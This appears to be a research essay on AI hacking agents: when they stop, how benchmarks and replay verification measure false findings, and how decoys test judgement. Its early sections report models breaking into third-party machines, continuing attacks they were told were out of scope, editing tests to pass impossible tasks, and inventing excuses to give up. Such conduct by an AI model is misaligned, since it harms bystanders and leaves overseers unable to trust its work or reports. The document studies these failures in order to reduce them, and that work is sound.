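Even that may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, with up to ten further actions, the model backed off in 5.5% of replays. Anthropic is unsure whether each decision to continue is independent of the previous one. If it is, and the chance of backing off stays at 5.5% for every ten actions, the model would back off within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 400 actions about 90% of the time. If the decisions are closely linked, a model that continues once might continue indefinitely.

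### An exit command that failed

The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to stop. In January 2026, it accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. According to Anthropic, the model recognised this and issued a command to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other permitted ways to reach the target, and when those failed, it broke into a third party's machine.

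Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort. It had correctly judged that it could not finish, and a working abort command would probably have ended the run before it reached anybody else's machine. The attempts do not excuse what the model did next, since it could have waited or repeated the command until its tokens ran out. But they show that an agent can correctly judge that it cannot finish a task and still keep going because the harness gives it no way to stop. Builders who follow an attack path from start to finish to check that it works could test the abort command in the same way.

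### Offering a way out

The internal research model had no exit command when its target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an extra instruction that allowed the model to end the task with a specific command, without penalty, if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification.

When the replays began as the model discovered that its target was gone, it abandoned the task every time, within four turns. When they began about 110 actions later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task in only 40% of replays, even though it had ten turns to decide.

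By the later point, the model may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent work. It had also found other systems by then, so it may no longer have thought the task was impossible. Under either explanation, an exit is most useful if the agent knows about it when something first goes wrong.

The instruction combined a command, a promise that using it would carry no penalty, and a statement that environments sometimes fail. That statement weakens the existence guarantee, because an agent that knows the test might be broken can attribute its failure to the test rather than to a route it has not yet found. The replays do not show which part of the instruction made the difference. An experimenter could find out by adding the parts one at a time.

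The wording of an exit instruction also determines when an agent can use it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of quitting as a safety measure for agents, includes two versions of such an instruction. The simpler one tells the agent that it can quit at any time. The more detailed one calls quitting a responsibility and lists when the agent must not quit and when it must, such as when it cannot rule out harm from any of its possible next actions. Anthropic's instruction covered only failures of the environment, so an agent that had searched a working target and found nothing could not honestly have used it. A test with clean targets would also need to let the agent stop by reporting that it found nothing.

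### The same choice in coding

Experiments on coding agents provide larger samples. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, and alters the automatic tests so that they contradict the written instructions. One version duplicates a test and gives the copy a different expected result, so no honest program can pass both. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

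The prompt told agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. But the harness required a fixed number of turns and returned each failed submission with feedback, so agents had no proper way to stop. Under these conditions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run at once by submitting a phrase to request human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. The exit reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the tasks, so this option is not enough for every model. The agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks dropped relatively little.

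Stricter wording helped too, but unevenly. On a set of shorter programming problems, switching from a loose prompt to the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated on 33% under the strictest prompt. On the software repairs, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives results for newer models on impossible tasks performed through a computer's graphical interface. A prompt against cheating lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

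In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate on solvable repairs from 80% to 83%, averaged over all the models, but it also raised the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. An evaluator who tested only solvable tasks would miss the increase in cheating. Difficulty did not seem to drive the cheating, since agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones.

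These results probably overstate how much an exit would help on a clean network. A coding agent can find the contradiction by reading the tests, but a clean network contains no contradiction. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, distinguishes reasons not to act that an agent can detect before using any tool from those that emerge only as it works. On a clean network, the reason to stop emerges only gradually, as searches fail, and the agent can never be certain. A vanished target is much easier to recognise, which may be why the research model used its exit so quickly.

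### Interrupting an agent

An agent that has already begun acting harmfully may need an interruption to stop. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost most of its effect on Mythos 5 after one turn. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, 55% when one of the model's own turns came between them, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. A reminder at the start of a run lasting thousands of turns would therefore probably have little effect by the end. A harness could repeat the reminder before risky actions, but the model might start to ignore text that it sees constantly.

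Clear, recent evidence also helped the model stop. In other replays, Anthropic added a line to the latest tool output stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded its malicious package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. But in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the same model continued its attack despite 16 corrections to its notes. Those corrections were in a summary of earlier work rather than the latest output, and the attack was further advanced. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

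Asking an agent about its conduct is a weaker interruption. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Opus 4.7 conceded more readily. When Anthropic asked who had authorised its access to the real company, it always admitted that it had no permission.

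Software can also block individual actions. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions and gives a reason when it blocks one. Anthropic estimates that this classifier would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and 66% of Mythos 5's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the company after a block and returned to reconnaissance, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary contest.

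A blocked agent still has a task to complete and may try again. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action, which gives them a chance to end the run.

An agent's reason for stopping also matters. In the 100 simulated scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or outside the scope. GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they held back. The researchers treat this classification as indicative because many transcripts contained mixed reasons. Still, GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that stops because an attack is difficult may not stop when the attack is easy.

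### Training agents to accept failure

Developers can also try to train the model itself to stop. Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task and rewards the model only for accepting failure. The model earns nothing if it tries to get around the obstacle. It can learn from this kind of task, but not from an impossible task that rewards only finding a flag, because it can never earn that reward.

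Rewarding a model for accepting failure could teach it to give up on every task. Suppose that 20% of the training tasks are impossible, and that the model earns one point for solving a solvable task or for accepting failure on an impossible one. A model that always quits immediately averages 0.2 points per task. A model that never quits averages 0.8 × *s*, where *s* is its success rate on solvable tasks. If *s* is below 25%, quitting immediately earns more. Training on very hard tasks could therefore teach a model to quit immediately, even if every reward was correct. A developer could reduce this risk by using fewer impossible tasks, or by rewarding the model for quitting only if it identifies the actual obstacle.

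Anthropic worried about laziness when it trained Mythos 5. It had early versions of a few such tasks, but it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It released the version trained without them because employees preferred it. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests than the version trained with them, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now regrets leaving the tasks out and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for laziness.

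The comparison between the two versions cannot isolate the effect of the tasks, because Anthropic had also changed the released version's rewards to penalise unnecessary questions. The penalty may have made the model more pleasant to work with, but it may also have discouraged it from asking for help, which is a useful alternative to continuing when a task seems impossible.

The later experiment, in which Anthropic gave a copy of the half-trained model more of these tasks, is better evidence. The half-trained model averaged about 5.2 on the ten-point scale of biased reasoning. Further training lowered the score in both the released model and the copy, but by more than twice as much in the copy. However, the scale measures how a model argues for its preferred action, and a model could argue more honestly and still stop too early or too late. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence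 that this training improves an agent's decisions about when to stop.

### Quitting too early

Some models already give up when they shouldn't. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Anthropic labelled 18.6% of the flagged episodes "Manufactured excuse to give up". In its example of this, the model calls a task infeasible, reconsiders, and then declares it impossible anyway.

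Late in training, about 2% of episodes were flagged, so manufactured excuses occurred in roughly 0.4% of all episodes. This figure does not measure how often the model quit too early, because the search would have missed any episode in which the model honestly but wrongly concluded it could not succeed.

Agents can easily make this kind of honest mistake in hacking. Models solved some AISI tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and an agent that quit those tasks at 10 million would have filed a careful but wrong null report every time. When nobody knows whether a task can be solved, an evaluator cannot tell whether quitting was a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up on ExploitGym bugs that they judged impossible to exploit, and they may have been right about some of them.

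*AgentAbstain* also counts excessive caution as a failure of judgement. Its tasks exclude cases where a user merely overrides a default, such as telling the agent to ignore the usual policy and send a message anyway. Rewarding agents for refusing such requests would teach them to refuse any unusual instruction. A penalty-free exit could create a similar problem in penetration testing if agents learned to give up after the first few failed attempts, which is a good reason to require agents to justify stopping.

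### Measuring both errors

An evaluator therefore needs two error rates: the share of clean targets on which the agent fails to stop and report that it found nothing, and the share of vulnerable targets on which it quits before finding the weakness. An agent that always quits immediately gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second, and an agent that never quits gets the reverse. The exit that Zhong and colleagues tested looks like a real improvement only because they also measured its effect on solvable tasks.

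Suppose that two agents both stop correctly on 90% of clean targets, but one quits too early on 5% of vulnerable targets and the other on 40%. They would score the same on a test made up entirely of clean targets, but a client would need to know which agent wrote a null report to judge how far to trust it. If 30 of 100 targets were vulnerable, about 98% of the first agent's null reports would be correct, compared with 84% of the second's. If 60 were vulnerable, the figures would be 92% and 60%.

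People who search for rare things also make the second error. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when targets were present half the time, and 30% when they were present 1% of the time, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes a common explanation, that people inspect less of the display before they answer that nothing is there. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* offers a different explanation for searches of moving displays.

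The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy, bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

Searching for less time when targets are rare can be sensible, since the stopping rule also gives a shorter search when a weakness is less likely. But people in these experiments could learn over many trials that targets were rare. An agent that keeps no memory between runs would have to get that expectation from its training or instructions. A developer who trained a model mostly on clean targets might therefore produce an agent that gives up early even on networks with a way in.

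## False findings when few targets are vulnerable

A null report is wrong when the agent has missed a weakness, but an agent can also report a weakness that does not exist. These false findings do little harm on a planted range. On a real network, where most hosts may be clean, they could make up most of the same agent's reports.

### What a flag checker leaves out

Submitting a wrong flag usually carries no penalty, so an agent that makes 20 false claims before it captures the flag scores the same as one that makes none. Many false claims never reach the checker, because an agent that wrongly believes a server is vulnerable has no flag to submit.

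In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a contest challenge called xben-090 without relying on its flag. They compared the agents' reports with a list of 20 vulnerabilities compiled by security researchers. Even agents that reported few vulnerabilities tended to have a high share of false reports. A score based on the flag would have missed both the additional vulnerabilities and the false reports.

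The number of false claims an agent makes about a vulnerable target does not show how often it would report a vulnerability in a clean one. Measuring that requires a test that includes clean targets.

### How prevalence changes the share of true reports

Let *s* be the agent's sensitivity, the chance that it correctly reports the weakness on a vulnerable host. Let *f* be its false-report rate, the chance that it reports a weakness on a clean host. If *p* is the prevalence, the agent makes true reports on a share *s·p* of all hosts and false reports on a share *f*(1 − *p*). The share of its reports that are true is

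*s·p* / (*s·p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, and that the agent examines 1,000 hosts.

| Vulnerable hosts | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The agent is equally good in every row. If a person needs two hours to check each report, finding a real weakness takes two hours when every host is vulnerable and almost seven hours when 5% are.

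When few hosts are vulnerable, an agent improves the accuracy of its reports much more by making fewer false reports than by missing fewer weaknesses. If 5% of hosts are vulnerable, finding every weakness would raise the share of reports that are true only from 30% to 34%. Reducing the share of safe hosts wrongly reported as vulnerable from 10% to 1% would raise the share of true reports to 81%.

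In his 2025 Black Hat talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security firm XBOW, compared testing for vulnerabilities to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Dolan-Gavitt argues that vulnerabilities are rare too, so a test for them has to be extremely accurate.

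The existence guarantee could also raise the false-report rate itself. Suppose an agent sees a suspicious response that is eight times as likely from a vulnerable host as from a clean one. If the agent knows that 5% of hosts are vulnerable, it should put the chance of a weakness at about 30% and keep checking. If it assumes that half are vulnerable, it will put the chance at about 89% and may file a report. An agent that has practised only on ranges might therefore accept weaker evidence than it should. None of the measurements below compares agents with and without the guarantee, so the size of this effect is unknown.

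### Errors per target and errors per report

The formula counts hosts, so the 100% in the table's top row means only that every host the agent flagged had some weakness. The agent could still have described the wrong weakness. Most published figures count reports instead. Conde and colleagues use precision, the share of an agent's reports, excluding duplicates, that match a known flaw.

An agent's precision on a planted test is a poor guide to its precision on a clean network. Suppose an agent files four false reports on every target. Its precision is 90% on an application where it also finds 36 real flaws, 50% on one where it finds four, and zero on a clean target, even though the agent behaves the same way each time.

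An evaluator also needs both numbers because the false-report rate per target has the opposite fault. It counts a host with one false report the same as a host with 20, so two agents could each file false reports on 10% of clean hosts while one creates 20 times as much work for the people who check them.

Precision is more common because people can check every report, whereas nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *SoK*, a review of AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities. The precision figures they collected range from about 5% for reports that the software project curl received in 2025 to 97% at another project, wolfSSL. Both the quality of the reporters and the code they searched differed, so the figures don't rank reporters by skill. The same applies to the validity rates that Lin and colleagues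 measured for ARTEMIS, which come from a single network.

### Types of false finding

Some false findings start from a real clue, such as a program's version number that matches a published flaw the owner has already fixed. A setting can mislead an agent in the same way. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a test in which a model reported that an attacker could impersonate other users because a network had a certain kind of delegation switched on. A second model pointed out that this kind of delegation did not allow the attack.

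In other cases the agent misreads a response. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that thought it had read a password file on the target, but a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read the one on its own machine.

The test by dos Santos gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Three Claude Opus models searched a Windows network with planted weaknesses, without any independent check on their claims, and made seven to nine false findings per run. In 34% of these, the model mistook an error message for success. In 28%, it assumed that a password or other credential worked because it had the right format, and in 38% it relied on command output it had invented. The author worked alone and was testing their own tool, which performed much better than the unaided models, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison. Still, the test shows that false findings can be frequent even when there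 are many real weaknesses to find.

A report can also exaggerate a real weakness. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a review of 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had said. These flaws may not have been marginal, but their ratings would have misled a client deciding what to repair first. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, warns that language models can turn unreliable scanner alerts into reports that look rigorous, which makes exaggeration harder to notice.

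Finally, an agent may report something that the owner did on purpose. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received a report from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of the project's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the fourth an ordinary bug.

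Curl is close to a clean target. Its developers have scanned and tested it for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The formula predicts a low share of true findings in such code even from a good searcher. One true finding out of five fits that prediction, though five are too few to estimate a rate. The same report described about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. The model was mostly right about how the code behaved, but less often right when it called that behaviour a security flaw.

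The security firm VulnCheck questions Anthropic's later figure that 91.4% of Mythos Preview's findings were true, citing curl's experience. It points out that Anthropic's public record contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison doesn't refute the figure, because a duplicate may still be a real flaw.

An agent can also report a real flaw without having found evidence of it. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 225 matched pairs of tests on a vulnerable web shop. In one run of each pair, software between the agent and the shop altered certain responses, for example by making a successful attack look like a failed login. The researchers gave credit only if the agent had obtained evidence of the flaw, reported it, and made a claim that the record supported. In the database attacks, the altered responses led agents to take a median of 14 extra actions,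 yet no model recovered a supported finding. An evaluator who only compared reports with a list of known flaws would give full credit for a lucky guess, even though the same guess would be a false finding on a clean target.

### False reports in penetration tests

In their main experiment, Conde and colleagues tested three agent systems, two of them with four different models, on three deliberately vulnerable web applications. The applications had 108 known flaws: 60 in one, 28 in another and 20 in xben-090. They ran each combination three times on each application. The agents received only the application's address and an instruction to "find and exploit all vulnerabilities in the target system", which correctly implied that there were some to find.

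An AI judge compared each report with the list of flaws, and an algorithm ensured that each flaw counted only once. On 50 findings that people had already classified, the judge made about one error per trial. A report that matched no listed flaw counted as false, even if it described a real flaw that the researchers had missed. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend that experts regularly review unmatched reports and update the list.

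Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the best overall balance between finding flaws and avoiding false reports, with a precision of 81%. The open-source agent Strix reached about 95% precision with the same model, but the share of known flaws it found was 19 percentage points lower. PentAGI, another open-source agent, had a precision of about 70%. The large differences between systems that used the same model suggest that the harness strongly affects false findings.

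Claude Code found real flaws at a fairly steady pace, but in one run on the 28-flaw application its false reports rose rapidly in the second half, just as it began to run out of new real flaws to find. Something similar happened near the end of another run on that application. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* presents this as a drop in quality that can't be seen in end-of-run totals. Ethiack sells a competing agent, which came first when the company added it to the benchmark, and five of the six people who wrote *From Controlled to the Wild* work there. Ethiack has published the method and the list of flaws so that others can check the results.

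Two runs on one application are weak evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. As an agent finds the real flaws, the rest of the application becomes more like a clean target. If the agent keeps making false reports at the same rate, they will make up a growing share of what it files. Claude Code's runs on the 60-flaw application did not show this late decline, perhaps because it still had many flaws left to find.

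Any weakness an agent reports on a clean target is a false finding. In the earlier example, 30% of targets have a weakness and the agent finds an existing one at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Suppose it also makes false reports on clean targets at a rate of 0.005 per hour. If it stops after 13.5 hours, it will have reported a weakness on about 7% of the clean targets, and 83% of all the targets it reports will be vulnerable. If it continues for 100 hours, it will have reported 39% of the clean targets, and only 52% of all the targets it reports will be vulnerable. An agent that never gives up because it believes in the existence guarantee therefore wastes effort and files more false reports.

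Repeating the search can also raise the share of findings that are false. When Conde and colleagues pooled the findings from three runs, Strix with Sonnet found nearly twice as large a share of the known flaws and stayed fairly precise, but PentAGI with Sonnet became much less precise. Ethiack reports that on xben-090, 75% of PentAGI's true findings appeared in all three runs, so the extra runs added few real flaws to offset the new false ones.

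With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and 5% of hosts vulnerable, 30% of the reports from a single run would be true. Accepting a report from any of three independent runs would lower that share to 16%, while accepting only reports made by at least two of the three would raise it to 63%. Real runs are unlikely to be independent, since the same model may misread the same response every time. Conde and colleagues found that false reports followed broadly similar patterns across runs on the same application.

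### Code that only looks vulnerable

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, a set of 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. AWS uses 9,695 of them for scoring, about half vulnerable and half safe. The safe samples contain a pattern that often indicates a flaw, along with something that blocks the attack. For example, a program may pass a visitor's input to a database, but in a form that the database cannot run as a command.

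AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict. The other, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit, made models much less likely to call code vulnerable. The table gives AWS's error rates for three of the models and the results of applying the formula to those rates.

| Model and prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerable code missed | True reports if 50% is vulnerable | True reports if 5% is vulnerable |
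|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 70% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof-of-exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, proof-of-exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 87% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof-of-exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% | 57% | 6% |

With the direct prompt, the models caught nearly all the vulnerable code, mainly because they called most code vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 99% on a test without safe samples. AWS considers keeping both error rates below 10% the minimum for practical use, and no model did so with either prompt.

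These rates overstate how often models would flag ordinary safe code as vulnerable. AWS repeatedly tested its samples on leading models and discarded those that the models easily got right. A typical program contains many files that nobody would find suspicious. The last column therefore shows how prevalence affects reports only for unusually deceptive code.

The results are also limited evidence about networks. The models had to decide in a single response and could not run anything. A hacking agent can send a request and see whether an attack works, which should eliminate many false findings. But it usually cannot see the code or settings behind a server, so it may not know why an attempt failed. There is also no obvious way to convert an error rate per code sample into one per host, since a host may run thousands of files and depend on devices elsewhere.

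The samples most relevant to networks are a group of 2,707 in which the same code appears in different surroundings. In some, a network rule or a limit on an account's permissions makes the flaw impossible to exploit. AWS reports that models did worse on these samples, often flagging the code and ignoring the rule next to it. Engineers at AISI had a similar problem when models reviewed the source of its cloud platform. An agent on a real network could easily make this mistake, but the code results don't measure how often it would.

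Direct measurements are harder to get for networks. Lbath and colleagues left network configuration out of their review because there is no comparable way to check whether a finding is correct.

### Replaying the exploit

The main remedy is to verify the agent's claims independently. In Dolan-Gavitt's method, the agent supplies evidence, such as a web request, and software with no AI repeats the attack and checks the result. The software ignores the agent's explanation, so a false claim cannot pass just because it is well written.

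| Claimed flaw | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reading files or running code on a server | Whether the agent has obtained a secret string from the server's disk |
| Sending commands to a database | Whether the agent has obtained a secret string from the database, or whether commands to pause change the response time |
| Making a server contact internal systems | Whether the agent has obtained a secret string from an internal web server |
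| Running a script in a visitor's browser | Whether the script runs when an automated browser opens the page |
| Redirecting visitors to another site | Where the automated browser ends up |
| Corrupting a site's stored pages | Whether a later, normal request returns the corrupted page |
| Reading another user's private data | Whether the agent has obtained a string that a person hid there |

Secret strings are the most reliable evidence because an agent is very unlikely to guess them, but someone has to put them on the target first, as with the marker file described earlier. If the target's owner does not cooperate, XBOW can still check for some flaws with a browser or by timing responses. For others it uses rougher tests, which produce somewhat more false positives.

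Replay removes false findings based on invented output, misread responses or a version number alone, because none of these provides a working attack. XBOW relied on replay in a large-scale search of public software packages, attacking each package 100 times for each of up to four types of flaw. With 400 attempts on a package, a false-report rate of 0.1% per attempt would give a one-in-three chance of at least one false report. At the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting.

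The checking software can also have faults. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases in which a model passed the browser check without finding a flaw in the target. In one, the software did not verify what kind of address the agent had supplied. An agent that expects every target to have a solution may be especially likely to find such shortcuts, because a passed check looks like the solution.

The software that checks claims can also be made more or less strict. To confirm that an attacker can read files on a server, it could accept one request that returns a well-known system file, but this lets through more false claims. It could instead require a program that fetches any file the software specifies, which would reject some real flaws that work only in limited cases.

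A successful replay does not show that the behaviour is a flaw. Many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file, so an agent could demonstrate this and still be wrong to report it. Replay would not have settled the three disputed curl findings, because the disagreement was about what curl is supposed to do. Replay also does not establish severity, so a report that exaggerates it could pass.

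Some real flaws are difficult to confirm by automatic replay. Dolan-Gavitt names flaws that let people see records they shouldn't and flaws in business rules, such as a shop that lets customers apply a discount twice. Software can repeat the request, but judging whether the result is a flaw requires knowing what the shop's owner intended. Hidden strings help confirm flaws that expose private information, but not flaws that let somebody change an order or a price.

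Despite the talk's title, people still rejected many of XBOW's reports. Lbath and colleagues note that in mid-2025, companies on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne judged 72% of the agent's 886 closed reports to be genuine. It is unclear how many of the remaining 28% had passed a replay.

Another model could examine the claims that software cannot check. In 2025, Dolan-Gavitt thought that language models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings, but expected that this might change. That has since happened, at least for software. By November 2026, Lbath and colleagues had found several AI systems that discovered and validated flaws without human help and were right about as often as experts. In one case, a security firm confirmed 96% of a commercial agent's findings. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a model may be influenced by the report it is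 judging. Its system therefore tries to run the attack where possible, and otherwise states which conditions remain unresolved.

### Why replay cannot confirm absence

A replay needs only one working attack to succeed. If a replay fails, it shows that this particular attack did not work under those conditions, but a slightly different attack might. To confirm that a host is clean, the software would have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

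A failed attack isn't enough to show that a software repair is correct. *PatchBench* (2026) tested AI agents' repairs of known vulnerabilities by repeating the original attack and applying stricter checks. Counting a repair as correct whenever the original attack failed overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83. One agent blocked the attack in 96% of tasks but properly solved only 42%. Part of that gap may come from repairs that stopped the program from working as it should, so the gap doesn't measure how often the flaw survived.

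AWS makes the same point about judging whether code is safe. An agent can confirm a vulnerability by trying an attack and seeing it succeed, but it can't observe a similar event that proves code is safe, and a model asked again may only repeat its first judgement.

Replay can make the absence of a report slightly less informative. Suppose it cuts the false-report rate from 10% to 0.5% but also rejects some real findings, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. If 5% of hosts are vulnerable, the share of reports that are true rises from 30% to 88%, but the share of unreported hosts that are vulnerable also rises, from 1.2% to 1.6%.

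## Decoys and harmless services as tests of an agent's judgement

Most of what a hacking agent finds on a real network is of no use to it, so it has to decide which machines to leave alone, when to drop a lead and what to believe. A contest challenge tests little of this judgement if the agent can reach only the vulnerable service. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by adding harmless services, dead ends and decoys, each of which tests a different decision.

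A harmless background service is ordinary software, such as a database, with no known flaw. It tests the agent's choice of target. A dead end is a lead that looks promising but never reaches the objective, such as a password for an account with no useful permissions. It tests whether the agent abandons a lead after a sensible amount of effort. A decoy tests whether the agent checks what it has found before using or reporting it. When the decoy is a whole monitored machine, security professionals call it a honeypot. Legitimate users have no reason to visit a honeypot, so any visitor is probably an intruder.

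The three mistakes have different consequences. An agent that chooses targets badly is slow but may still succeed. One that cannot abandon a lead may use its whole budget on one host. One that takes bait may set off an alarm or give its client a false finding. A score that counts only captured flags does not show which of these mistakes an agent made.

### Harmless services on the same host

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, built 510 hosts, each with exactly one vulnerable service. Thirty hosts ran nothing else. The others also ran one, three, five or seven harmless services, chosen at random from 14 programs common on the internet. The agent received only the network's address range and had to gain command-line control of the host. The researchers tested 230 hosts, with five attempts on each, and counted a host as compromised if any attempt succeeded.

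The table compares the researchers' harness, TermiAgent, with VulnBot, an earlier system designed for contests. The VulnBot column shows its average results across four models.

| Services on the host | Hosts tested | TermiAgent with DeepSeek-V3 | TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B | VulnBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 57% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 62% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 50 | 60% | 42% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 50 | 52% | 58% | 1.5% |
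| 8 | 50 | 48% | 72% | 1.5% |

VulnBot did worse on busier hosts, but it had only 27 successes. TermiAgent did slightly worse on them with one model and much better with the other. Harmless services are unlikely to have helped it, so the differences probably reflect chance or the particular flaws on the hosts in each group. There is no clear sign that up to seven harmless services hinder TermiAgent.

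TermiAgent organises its notes by service and shows the model only those relevant to its current decision. When Mai and colleagues turned this feature off, TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B lost 79 of the 118 hosts it had previously compromised. The largest group of losses, nearly 20, was on hosts with eight services, and the researchers infer that the feature is critical on such hosts. But TermiAgent had also compromised the most hosts in that group, 36, so it lost about half of them, compared with two-thirds overall. The feature clearly helps, but these figures do not show that it helps more on hosts with more services.

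Eight services are also few enough for an agent to try them all. Choosing well matters more when there are too many targets to investigate every one.

### Many targets at once

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 web services from past contests into one environment. All 40 are vulnerable, so each can draw the agent's attention away from the others, but none is harmless. Gemini 3 Pro captured the most flags, 11 of the 40, and five other models captured between five and eight each. Seven of the 50 flags that the six models found were wrong.

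The harness does much of the target selection. It queues every service its initial scan finds and sends agents to each in turn, with a fixed budget per service. The models have more influence over when to give up. Each agent reviews its progress after using 50% and 80% of its budget, and can ask for more if it has a good reason to continue. After three agents have failed on a service, another model can suggest a change of direction. The harness marks a service as a dead end after a set number of attempts without a finding of at least medium severity.

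Every service had a flag, so none of these dead ends was real, and the benchmark cannot show whether an agent can tell a hopeless target from a difficult one. Rani and colleagues wanted to recreate the uncertainty of contest players who do not know which challenges they can solve. Their agents were uncertain about their own ability, but not about whether the services had flaws.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measures how a wider choice of targets affects agents' success rate and cost. The two security companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents, and an experienced penetration tester solved all ten in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine when given one site at a time. When given the whole domain that hosted the sites, the models solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as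 much, though still only $1 to $10.

Wiz Research and Irregular attribute the higher cost to poor prioritisation. The agents jumped between sites and tested for superficial problems, whereas the human tester focused on a site once it looked promising. The tests date from 2025, so a wide scope may hinder current models less.

The existence guarantee probably still held under the wide scope. According to SC World's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the models had to find all ten flags across the domain, which implies that the flags were there. The extra cost therefore came mainly from not knowing where to look, which also limited agents in Liu and colleagues' web tests.

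### A lead that went nowhere

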